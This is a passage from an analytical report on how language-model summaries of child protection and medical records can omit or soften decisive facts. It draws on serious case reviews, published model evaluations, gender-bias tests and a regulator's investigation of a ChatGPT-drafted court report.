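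More recent figures show a similar age pattern. Of the 60 rapid reviews in the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Q4 rapid review analysis* (2026), on incidents from January to March 2026, 48% concerned a child under one. Agencies have had little time to build up records on a baby, so much of what they know about the danger to that baby will be in records about other people. In 18 of the reviews (30%), a theme was "hidden males", meaning fathers, partners and other men in a child's life whom professionals overlooked or knew little about.

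### Seven kinds of fact that get lost

The reviews suggest that seven kinds of fact need particular attention in a summary. The grouping is practical, and a fact can belong to several kinds.

| Kind of fact | Example from a review | Where the fact was |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signals that matter only as a pattern | Five referrals about Star Hobson in one year | Children's services had them |
| Old events | Urfan Sharif's violence, known from Sara's infancy | Council, police and court records |
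| Facts in a sibling's or another adult's file | Courts had removed the four older siblings of baby Victoria Marten | Files on her parents and siblings |
| Facts from relatives and neighbours | Photographs of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes's bruises | The police had them, but the MASH did not |
| The child's own words and behaviour | Sara Sharif's change in demeanour | Adults around her saw it |
| Missed appointments | Hamzah Khan, aged four, repeatedly not brought for health care | Health records |
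| Corrections to earlier accounts | Kouao accused Manning of sexually abusing Victoria Climbié, then withdrew the accusation | Haringey council's file |

Weak signals are easy to lose because dropping any one of them seems harmless. If a summary has a 60% chance of including each of five minor referrals, independently of the others, the reader will see three on average and will have only about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of seeing all five. Three referrals look like a complete list, so the reader may not suspect that any are missing.

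Old events get less attention than recent ones, and a favourable decision can make them seem settled. *Sara Sharif* (Dalton, 2025) concludes that failings over many years "cumulatively laid the foundations" for the abuse. Reading only the last year of Sara's file would give a poor idea of the danger she was in.

Baby Victoria Marten died in early 2023, while her parents were hiding from the authorities. They had concealed the pregnancy, so agencies had no file on her to summarise. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Protecting all vulnerable babies better* (2026) uses her death to examine how services protect babies more widely. The Panel's *National review calls for urgent action to protect vulnerable unborn babies* lists recurring risks, including repeated removal of earlier children, concealed pregnancies and frequent moves. If an agency tells its software to summarise one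 child's record at a time, the text given to the model may leave out the most important fact about a newborn, such as the removal of older siblings.

Information from relatives gets lost because professionals often doubt the source. The doubt is sometimes justified, since separated parents and feuding families do make false reports. A summary should therefore record who reported the concern, what evidence they gave and whether anyone checked it. *Child Protection in England* (2023), a short briefing on the Arthur and Star review, notes that relatives in both cases gave professionals evidence of physical abuse as well as their opinions. A phrase such as "family members raised concerns" would omit that evidence, including the photographs.

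A child may say nothing or be too young to speak. Sara's reviewers treated her change in demeanour as her voice, and found that nobody had heard it. Observations of demeanour tend to be brief and tentative ("quieter than usual today"), and they look unimportant beside a police report. In Victoria Climbié's case there was little to summarise, because her Haringey social worker saw her four times, for less than half an hour in total, and barely talked to her.

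Hamzah Khan died in Bradford in 2009, and police found his body almost two years later. His mother had repeatedly not brought him to health appointments, and his GP practice eventually took him off its list because he never came. Nobody treated the removal as information about a small boy whom no doctor was seeing. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Safeguarding children who are not in school* (2026) now tells health staff to record non-attendance and escalate repeat missed appointments, and asks all professionals to consider cumulative harm. Each missed appointment may be with a different service, so it is hard for any one service to see the total.

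Corrections are the hardest kind of information to handle, because a summary can mislead by giving them too much weight or by leaving them out. In November 1999 Kouao told Haringey social services that Manning had sexually abused Victoria, and she took it back the next day. "Allegation made and withdrawn" would be true, but the reader also needs to know that no one interviewed Victoria about it before or after the withdrawal. If a paediatrician had later established that the mark on baby Sam's cheek was a birthmark, a summary that mentioned the bruise but not the correction could lead to an unjustified investigation of his parents.

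Models can drop similar facts for technical reasons, so the list is also a reasonable starting point for an agency's audit.

### Facts nobody recorded and facts nobody read

Some of the facts lost in these cases were never in a file that the decision-maker could open, so even a complete summary of the council's file would have lacked them. Sara's neighbours heard worrying sounds from her home, and some told the reviewers that they had not reported them for fear of being called racist. Nurses at the second hospital that treated Victoria Climbié noticed how frightened she was of Kouao but left much of what they saw out of her notes. Arthur's photographs were held by another agency.

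Other facts were in the file, but nobody connected them. Examples include Urfan Sharif's early history and the failed support plans that a worker with start again syndrome sets aside. Summaries can make a difference only with this second group. A good summary could put the 2013 referral and the 2023 bruise together on a page that a duty worker has time to read, while a bad one adds another point at which such facts can be lost.

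People disagree about which group is larger. Much recent policy in England concerns children who are out of professionals' sight, such as those who leave school for home education, as Sara did four months before her death. The charity Victoria Climbié Foundation UK rejects that emphasis in its *VCF Response to Child Safeguarding Practice Review for Sara Sharif* (2025). It argues that Sara "was not hidden", because services had known her throughout her life. In its view, the recurring failure is that professionals document injuries but then don't protect the child.

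National figures give the Foundation some support. In 2022-23, children's social care already knew the family in over three-quarters of the cases that the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel analysed. Those families would normally have had a file, but it may have been thin, about something else, or closed years earlier. Munro's percentages count inquiry reports rather than facts, so neither source shows how often the decisive fact was already on file.

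The boundary between the two groups also depends on which records the summary covers. Arthur's photographs were available to the police but not to the hub, so a summary of both agencies' records could have included them. A careful summary can also include gaps that are visible from the file. Sam's file has no medical opinion on his bruise, and a summary for the new worker could note that, though it couldn't supply what a paediatrician would have said.

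Even a fact that is recorded, summarised and read may not affect what workers decide. Bradford's workers knew about the referrals on Star and had a reason to discount them. A one-page list of all five referrals, with dates, sources and injuries, would have made that reason harder to sustain, because workers would have had to explain every report at once. But Munro's evidence suggests that some would have kept their first view of the family anyway.

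## How well do language models handle welfare records in published studies?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to measure how many risk indicators, such as bruises, old referrals or missed appointments, a language model keeps when it summarises a real or invented child protection file. Some councils or suppliers may have counted omissions privately, but the share of indicators that a typical summary leaves out is not publicly known.

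Researchers have tested language models on the related tasks of picking out relevant case notes, detecting risk factors such as firearms, and summarising adults' care records. A regulator has also investigated a court report that a child protection worker drafted with ChatGPT. Most models in these studies are small, because confidentiality rules push researchers and agencies towards software that runs on their own machines.

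### Picking out the notes that matter

Moon and colleagues worked with a Toronto agency that was worried about staying involved with some families for too long. After the first month of a case, the caseworker and the family draw up a service plan with long-term objectives and shorter-term activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could identify which case notes showed work on those activities.

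The researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). They prompted it to summarise a case note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary indicated progress on a given activity. They took 25 cases from each quarter of the range of case lengths, for a total of 100 cases and 6,031 notes. The first author read and labelled every note, and took doubtful ones to two co-authors who work at the agency.

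| Case length | Agreement with human labels | Kappa | Relevant notes missed | Irrelevant notes picked | Relevant notes missed per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 1.5 |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 13.5% | 32.4% | 3 |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 14.6% | 47.0% | 5 |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 13.4% | 38.2% | 7.5 |

The last column is an estimate from the published error rates and note counts.

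Kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

**Kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the shortest cases, the model and the human reader agreed on 80.4% of notes. Given how often each answered yes, they would have agreed on about 50.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.804 − 0.505) ÷ 0.495, or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and those above 0.80 as almost perfect.

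Agreement fell in longer cases because the model picked too many irrelevant notes. Plans use phrases with particular meanings in child welfare, such as "safety plan" or "support system", and the model accepted any note about safety or support in general. The researchers had also replaced people's names with labels, so the model often couldn't determine whether the right person had done what the plan required.

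The model's miss rate hardly changed with case length, so it missed more relevant notes in longer cases. It missed one or two per case in the shortest group, where cases had about 21 notes, and seven or eight per case in the longest group, where they averaged 124.

According to one note the model missed, a client had come into hospital on the 17th, had been "put on a Form 1", and was now staying voluntarily. In Ontario, a Form 1 allows a doctor to have someone held for up to 72 hours for a psychiatric assessment. The note gave the hospital's name only as an acronym and never mentioned mental health. A local caseworker would have recognised a psychiatric crisis, but the model did not connect the note with an activity about using mental health services.

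Selecting notes is a different task from summarising them, but a summary that relies on retrieval could lose the Form 1 note at the selection step. The prompt also had Llama summarise each note and base its yes or no answer on that summary, so some of the misses may have occurred because the summary left out the relevant facts. The study scored only the answers. Scoring the summaries against the notes as well would have come close to the missing test of recall.

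#### Concerns that the plan did not name

In all but the longest cases, roughly half to two-thirds of the notes in each period were relevant to the plan. In the longest cases, the share fell in the second half because new problems arose that the plan did not cover. For example, the plan might be for a parent to build positive communication with a child, but then a court puts the parent under house arrest, so the parent cannot leave home to visit. Notes about the arrest are irrelevant to the plan, so a model that skipped them would be correct under the study's scoring.

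If an agency asks for a summary of "progress against the plan", the summary could follow that instruction exactly and still leave out the most serious event of the year. For example, if baby Sam's plan had covered only his mother's low mood, the summary could have left out the bruise.

Some disagreements between model and human labels had no clear right answer. One plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a family mediator, but the caseworker unwillingly ended up mediating between them. Agency staff could see arguments for and against counting the notes about this as progress.

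Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is too small to be a good guide to the best current models. A larger model would very probably recognise Form 1, since it is a public legal form, but might still fail to recognise a family centre's local nickname. It could also read the whole case at once, which would help it work out who "she" is. A better model would not fix the problem of new concerns, because the instruction causes it.

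Researchers were still using the labels in August 2026, when Moon, Tamura and Guha applied the same model to 37,201 notes on 583 families in *The Accuracy Trap*. They scored each family's risk as the share of its notes that did not show progress on its goals, then studied how ranking families by this score divides scarce help between inner and outer Toronto.

The error rates in the table suggest that such a score would make the longest cases, in which new dangers were emerging, look slightly safer on average than the shortest ones. About 47% of notes in the shortest cases and 55% in the longest were not relevant to the plan according to the human labels, but these figures would be about 42% and 40% according to the model's labels.

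### Detecting a risk factor when someone asks about it

In an extraction task, the model gets a document and a specific question, such as whether the document mentions a firearm. Extraction is the best-studied use of language models on child welfare text, and the results are good.

Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, used investigation summaries written by caseworkers in Michigan to build four tests, one each for domestic violence, substance problems, opioids and firearms. Each test had 500 documents, half with the risk factor and half without. They mainly tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

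A model with 4 billion parameters and extended reasoning reached a kappa of 0.96 on opioids and 0.93 on substance problems. It could run on a computer costing $2,000 to $3,000, and took just over three seconds per document on the researchers' more powerful workstation. At that speed, relabelling all 6,031 Toronto notes would take less than six hours, so anyone with access to the records can quickly test a newer model on an old dataset.

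The firearms results also allow an estimate of misses. When half the documents are positive, kappa equals the share of positives found plus the share of negatives correctly rejected, minus 1. Qi and colleagues report that every model correctly rejected 99% to 100% of the documents without firearms, so nearly all the errors must have been misses.

| Qwen3 model | Kappa on firearms | Implied share of firearms cases missed |
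|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, standard | 0.28 | 71–72% |
| 1.7 billion, extended reasoning | 0.80 | 19–20% |
| 4 billion, extended reasoning | 0.89 | 10–11% |
| 32 billion, extended reasoning | 0.93 | 6–7% |

The paper concludes that extended reasoning mainly reduces false alarms. But there were almost no false alarms about firearms to reduce, so the gain there must have come from finding more of the firearms mentioned in the records. An agency that turned reasoning off to save time could therefore miss many risk indicators without seeing more false statements.

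The labels for firearms and opioids came from dictionaries of relevant terms, and 3% to 4% of the positive labels were wrong, so some of the best models' remaining misses may be labelling errors. The dictionaries also make the test easier than real reading, because a document that described a gun in unlisted words would not have counted as a positive.

Domestic violence was harder. The 4-billion-parameter model mislabelled 65 of the 500 documents (13%), for a kappa of 0.74. The people trained in social work who labelled the original documents agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. The paper gives the example of a mention of "mother's boyfriend", who may protect the family or threaten it.

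#### Which drug, and how often the model misses it

*Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on a harder task, identifying which of seven types of substance each record mentioned. The records came from one Midwestern US state, and a first step had already marked them as involving substance problems. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as the one that writes the DBS's referral summaries.

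A human reviewer checked 100 records that the model had flagged for each type of substance, or 98 for hallucinogens. All the alcohol and opioid flags were right, as were 99% of those for cannabis and stimulants and 92% for sedatives. Only 56% of the hallucinogen flags and 35% of the inhalant flags were right. In one record, the model took "acid" to mean LSD when it referred to a solvent for preparing crack cocaine.

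These percentages measure precision, so they don't show how often the model missed a drug. For comparison, the reviewer used records in which the model had found no substance problem, or a problem but no particular substance. This excludes records in which the model detected one drug but missed another, such as the mother's cannabis but not the father's heroin. Perron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure recall for each substance.

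In another part of the study, the researchers ran the model twice on about 15,000 records with the same prompt and settings. Both runs found substance problems in 7,707 of the records, but they did not always find the same drugs.

| Substance | Records flagged in both runs | Records flagged in only one run | Average share missed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 4,258 | 91 | 1% |
| Alcohol | 2,272 | 89 | 2% |
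| Opioids | 1,385 | 250 | 8% |
| Stimulants | 1,647 | 484 | 11% |

The last column assumes that every flag was correct. The reviewer found at least 99% of the sampled flags for these four types correct, so most records flagged in only one run probably did mention the drug, and the other run missed it. The true shares would be lower if wrong flags were more common among the records on which the runs disagreed, which is possible, and higher if both runs missed some drugs. Even so, the model probably missed roughly one in ten mentions of methamphetamine or cocaine, a much weaker result than its 99% precision.

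The paper also summarises earlier work. In 2024, Perron and other colleagues tested four open-source models on detecting substance problems and got F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 89% to 95%. In 2025, Stoll and colleagues found that a model's performance in classifying types of maltreatment exceeded the level of agreement among human reviewers. Researchers have since moved on to tasks that require judgement. *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks* (Stoll, Perron and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge parents' cooperation from child protection case reports.

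Extraction results probably overstate how well the same models would summarise. A model that reliably finds heroin use when asked about it may still leave it out when asked for half a page on the family. The documents were also single investigation summaries, much shorter than a full file. Flags also omit details a reader needs. The drug study's prompt counted treatment and recovery as mentions, so a mother two years into a methadone programme and a father who took heroin last week would get the same flag.

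These findings should apply to current models better than the Llama 3.1 findings do, because they concern reasoning models from 2025, of the kind agencies can run themselves. Newer models will probably miss fewer mentions of drugs and guns. But these tests can't show how a model chooses whether to include a gun, a bruise or a missed appointment when a summary doesn't have room for everything.

### The same record with the gender changed

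The strongest published evidence on summaries of social care records comes from adults' services. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether a model would summarise the same needs differently for a man and a woman, using a London council's needs assessments of older people written between 2010 and 2020.

Rickman used Llama 3 to make a second version of each record that changed only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". A program discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs about people with an average age of 82. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

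Because the two versions described identical needs, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences, but Gemma's showed many.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Difference for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 | 5% more |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 | 8% more |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 | 35% more |
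| "Complex" | 105 | 167 | 59% more |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 | 18 times as many |

The average differences in health terms are small, but some pairs of summaries differed a great deal. One man's summary reported that he was hospitalised after a fall and treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's version softened these to "subsequent health complications". Another man's summary reported "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the summary of the matching woman's record omitted the injury and referred only to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". A manager using this second pair to decide whom to visit first would probably choose the man.

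Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. A search of all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the record. The differences therefore came mainly from details left out of the women's summaries.

This swapped-attribute test would suit child protection records. An agency could change the surname or postcode in Sam's file, or change the source of a referral from a grandmother to a teacher, and check whether the bruise or the referral appeared in the summary equally often. Rickman has published the code and about 400 invented case notes, on which Gemma showed a similar pattern, so an agency could try the method before using real records.

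The test has limits that matter here:

- It measures unequal treatment, so a model that dropped the bruise from every version of Sam's file would pass.
- Some changes alter the meaning of a record. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence for this reason, but they make up a large part of child protection work.
- Models vary from run to run, so one differing pair proves little.
- The scoring software may itself be biased. Rickman rejected one program for measuring how positive a text sounds because it gave different scores to the original male and female records.

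Statistical significance is also a poor guide to harm. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in one pair of summaries, only the woman's included the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which could change how a worker treats her.

Google has replaced the version of Gemma that Rickman tested, so the findings on women's health are weak evidence about its current models. The differences between models are more likely to last. Two models of similar size from the same year gave opposite results on the same records, so an agency can't assume that a good result for one product applies to another, or to the next version. Even Llama 3's clean result may depend on the material, since Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias when Llama 3 summarised Wikipedia content.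 The records in this study were also all under about 500 words, so it did not test the models on long files, which are harder to summarise.

### A court report in Victoria

The clearest public example from child protection is a single case in Australia, in which a child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a report to help the Children's Court decide what should happen next to a young child. The court had removed the child under interim orders, and the parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child.

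*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes the resulting court report. One part recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part treated the same doll as a strength, because the parents had given the child "age-appropriate toys". The court report also called the sexual behaviour "alleged misconduct".

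The court report did include what the father had done, so this is softening in a drafted document rather than an omission from a summary. But a magistrate who turned straight to the family's strengths would have read a sign of sexual harm as evidence of good parenting.

The department had no access to the worker's prompts, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how the mistake happened. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered details of the case and that ChatGPT had failed to take their context into account. If the worker mentioned the doll but left out what the father did with it, neither ChatGPT nor a current model could have used that fact. A current model would, however, be much less likely to call the doll a strength if it had all the facts.

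The worker's manager approved the report. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one, and the errors did not change any decision about the child. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and resigned.

Senior staff then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. None seemed to have distorted the risk assessment as badly, and OVIC agreed after reading nine examples. The true number could be higher or lower than 100, because reviewers often couldn't tell whether poor content came from ChatGPT or from the unit's own poor practice, and sometimes disagreed about the same document.

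OVIC found that the department had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information secure or to keep it accurate, complete and up to date. Because the rule covers completeness, a serious omission might also breach it, although this case was about inaccuracy. In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to stop child protection staff using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to block a list of them, including Claude, Gemini and Copilot, until 5 November 2026.

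The reviewers had looked for signs such as American spelling, overly positive descriptions and unusually sophisticated language. Those signs can help identify chatbot-written text, but a plainly written paragraph that left out an injury might show none of them.

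## How often do summaries of medical records leave out important facts?

Medical researchers have counted how often language models leave out important facts, a count that child protection lacks. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, between 15% and 47% of notes or summaries written by language models left out at least one fact that reviewers considered relevant. In another study, five note-taking products omitted an average of a fifth of the key facts. The researchers counted different things, which explains much of the variation in their results.

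### Why medicine has the best measurements

To count omissions, researchers need a source they can examine and reviewers who can decide what matters in it, and medicine has both. Researchers can test a tool on published sets of mock consultations, in which real doctors interview actors, without exposing any patient's records. Doctors also roughly agree that a fact is important if leaving it out could change the diagnosis or the treatment. A child protection agency could ask whether leaving a fact out could change a decision about the child's safety, though its social workers might agree on the answer less often than doctors do.

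Patient charts, like child protection files, have many contributors, text copied from one entry to the next, and readers who are short of time. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that notes grew 60% longer over a decade and that doctors spend more than five minutes reviewing each patient's chart.

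But a chart concerns one patient, and its notes have standard headings for allergies, medication and examination findings, so both the model and the reviewer have a rough guide to what to look for. A child protection file concerns several people who may dispute each other's accounts, and it has no standard heading for a grandmother's doubts. Most tests of medical summaries also use short sources, such as one conversation or an 800-word note, while the average case at the Toronto agency had about 15,000 words. Many of the results below therefore apply more directly to tools that write up a visit than to tools that summarise a whole file.

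### 450 notes, checked sentence by sentence

The most detailed count is by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 mock GP consultations, which produced 450 notes in total. Most experiments varied GPT-4's instructions or the steps it took before writing.

Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note. They marked any sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, then looked in the transcript for clinically relevant sentences that the note had left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

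| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| All errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations per note. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because omissions are given as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences, and there were almost four times as many transcript sentences.

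The denominators also affect the paper's conclusion about harm. The notes contained 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with only 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error picked at random, but a reader uses the whole note.

Even the 3.45% understates the loss, because it is a share of all sentences in the transcripts, including greetings, small talk and repeated questions that no note should keep. The average consultation had 110 sentences. If 30 of them contained something worth recording, the average of 3.8 omissions would be 13% of the relevant sentences. Asgari and colleagues did not count the relevant sentences, so nobody can calculate recall from their figures.

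About 35% of the major omissions came from the patient's past medical, medication, family and social history. This is where a GP is most likely to record a parent's drinking or who else lives in the home.

#### How much the instructions mattered

In Experiment 3, the notes had 24 major omissions. For Experiment 8, the researchers rewrote the template and told GPT-4 to be highly detailed, to include all important negative findings (such as "no fever"), to keep any quantities, and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell to 10, minor ones from 114 to 74, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so it isn't clear which helped. An agency could try a similar rule, such as always stating a child's injuries with the child's age and the explanation given.

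GPT-4 also made more major errors in Experiment 5, where it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. Compared with Experiment 3, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. This may be because a short fact on its own loses the context that made it important, as Sam's bruise would if a list separated it from his age.

The largest improvement came in a series of experiments with a structured output format. Major omissions fell from 61 in Experiment 6 to none in Experiment 11, after several rounds of changes to the instructions. This is encouraging, but the researchers refined the instructions on the same 25 consultations they used to test them. Even with new consultations, finding no major omissions in 25 notes would be compatible with major omissions in up to 11% of notes.

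These four set-ups and Experiment 3 show that the average of 0.64 is a poor guide to any particular tool. Depending on its instructions, the same model produced between zero and 2.4 major omissions per note on the same consultations.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product, and one was its chief executive. They had a commercial reason to prefer low error rates, although they also published the experiments that went badly. They tested only a 2023 version of GPT-4.

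### Summaries of written records

Summarising existing notes is closer to what a social worker would want from a file summary. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) took doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department and had two OpenAI models turn each note into a discharge summary. Two doctors training in emergency medicine compared every summary with its note.

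| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Summaries with a relevant omission | 50% | 47% |
| Median length | 370 words | 235 words |

GPT-4's summaries were much more accurate than its predecessor's but left out almost as many facts. They were also over a third shorter, which may explain the omissions. An agency that upgrades its model should therefore not assume that omissions will fall as much as false statements.

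The summaries most often left out findings from the physical examination, including a cut on the patient's left side. One summary left out a concern that the patient had taken an overdose of paracetamol. A child protection worker would want to know about either of these if the patient were a child or a parent.

A senior emergency doctor rated each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, whereas Asgari and colleagues found that individual hallucinations were more dangerous than individual omissions. The test probably contributed to this difference, because in 15 hallucinations GPT-4 filled a gap left by the removal of identifying details from the notes. Most omissions would have done little harm, but two could have caused permanent harm. One summary left out an emergency stroke alert, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure.

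The source notes averaged about 800 words, and GPT-4's summaries were roughly 30% as long. A 500-word summary of an average Toronto case would be about 3% as long as the original. The model would have to leave out nearly everything, so the result would depend far more on which facts it selects than it does at 30%.

Kahl and colleagues studied a tool that summarises several notes at once, built into the records system made by Epic, a large American supplier. In 2024, ten doctors in San Diego tried it on recent patients' records and wrote comments on 147 summaries. The researchers classed 46 of the comments as about missing information and 5 as about hallucinations.

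The doctors wrote down what they happened to notice, and nobody checked every summary against its sources, so 46 in 147 (31%) is not an omission rate. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly the tool's maximum of 8,192 tokens (about 6,000 words) for the notes and summary together. In one case the tool could read only two notes. Current models accept far more text, so this cause of omissions should be less common now.

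Other errors involved facts in notes that the tool did read. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when it was recorded as severe in the cardiology note. The researchers counted this as a hallucination, but it also understated the severity of the condition. The tool used the same prompt for emergency doctors and family doctors, who need different information from a chart.

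More recently, Stanford University (2026) described software in daily use that drafts an account of a patient's hospital stay for the doctor to use or ignore. It produced 1,274 summaries in ten weeks, and according to TechTarget, doctors who gave safety feedback on 100 of them reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They saw no potential for harm in about 88% of unedited summaries. These doctors were discharging their own patients, so they had a fair chance of noticing a gap, which a social worker taking over an unfamiliar family would not have. A deliberate search also finds more omissions than readers notice. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used software to look for omissions in summaries of 25 hospital stays, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary.

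### Commercial note-taking products

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring recall, in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*. They played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five digital scribes and scored the notes against lists of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up earlier. The share of listed facts missing from a note therefore corresponds directly to lost recall.

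The five products omitted 20% of the key facts on average. The best omitted 13% and the worst, a free product, omitted 34%. The free product's notes were also the shortest, at 271 words compared with 446 to 516 for the others. Nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved omissions. For example, two products left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin.

Only 36% of the key facts appeared correctly in all five products' notes, and most of the rest appeared in only some. Results for one product may therefore not apply to another, as Rickman found with Llama 3 and Gemma.

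The largest recent test is by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. In June and August 2026 they ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, none of which the researchers had made, and collected 565 notes. They then used other language models to find the errors:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors.
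2. It rated 5,898 of these as having medium or high importance.
3. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every one of the 5,898, and a third model decided when they disagreed.

This left 618 verified errors in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). At least one verified omission remained in 15.4% of notes. In small blind samples, a doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 verified errors, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12.

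In one consultation, a doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Other notes left out the patient's answer to a question about allergies. One note also made a warning less urgent. The doctor had said that sudden weight gain called for urgent contact, but the note linked it to a routine follow-up appointment.

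Some of the errors counted in the 31.3% would be less common in a real clinic, because the products had no patient records to draw on and often made up a name, sex or date. Without those errors, the figure is 24.8%. The omission rate, however, is probably too low because of how the models judged omissions.

### Why the published rates differ so widely

Suppose ten files each have 100 sentences and ten important facts, and a model leaves one important fact out of each summary. Researchers could correctly report that it omitted 1% of the sentences, 10% of the important facts, or something important from 100% of the summaries.

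| Study | What the researchers counted | Who decided what mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences omitted | Two doctors per note | 3.45% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Key facts omitted | Two experts, in advance | 20% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with a verified omission | AI models told to reject doubtful cases | 15.4% |
| Stanford University tool | Summaries with a reported omission | Doctors using the tool | 25% |
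| Williams and colleagues | Summaries with a relevant omission | Two trainee doctors | 47% |

The notes in the first row had an average of 3.8 omissions each, so most of them probably had at least one. On the measure used in the last row, they might well have scored above 47%, even though the first row looks like the best result and the last like the worst. The rates also depend on the severity cut-off. If Asgari and colleagues had reported only major omissions, their 3.45% would have been 0.58%.

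The reviewers' standard can affect the measured error rate even more. Fox and colleagues had Opus 5 judge 1,295 of their possible errors, from 115 notes, under two instructions. It accepted 9.3% when told to reject anything it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes counted as having an error rose from 28% to 97%.

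A strict standard hides omissions more than fabrications. The models accepted 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check a possible fabrication against the transcript, but can nearly always argue that a missing fact didn't need to be in the note. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That seems fair if the reader will read the whole note, but less fair if a fact such as an allergy appears only in a paragraph about something else.

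Reviewers also disagree about which details are important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that two AI models grading the importance of the same details agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair, given written criteria, reached 0.66. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* that importance also depends on what the summary is for.

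The form of the output also affects how often facts are left out. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with video that had to fill in fixed details about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, about 2%, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. A missing dose is easier to notice when it leaves a blank box than when it is left out of free text.

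#### Few studies measure harm

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Six analysed how the summaries failed, and one analysed the risk to patients. Ten used only automatic scores, with no human judgement. More than half concerned radiology reports, which are shorter and narrower in scope than a case file.

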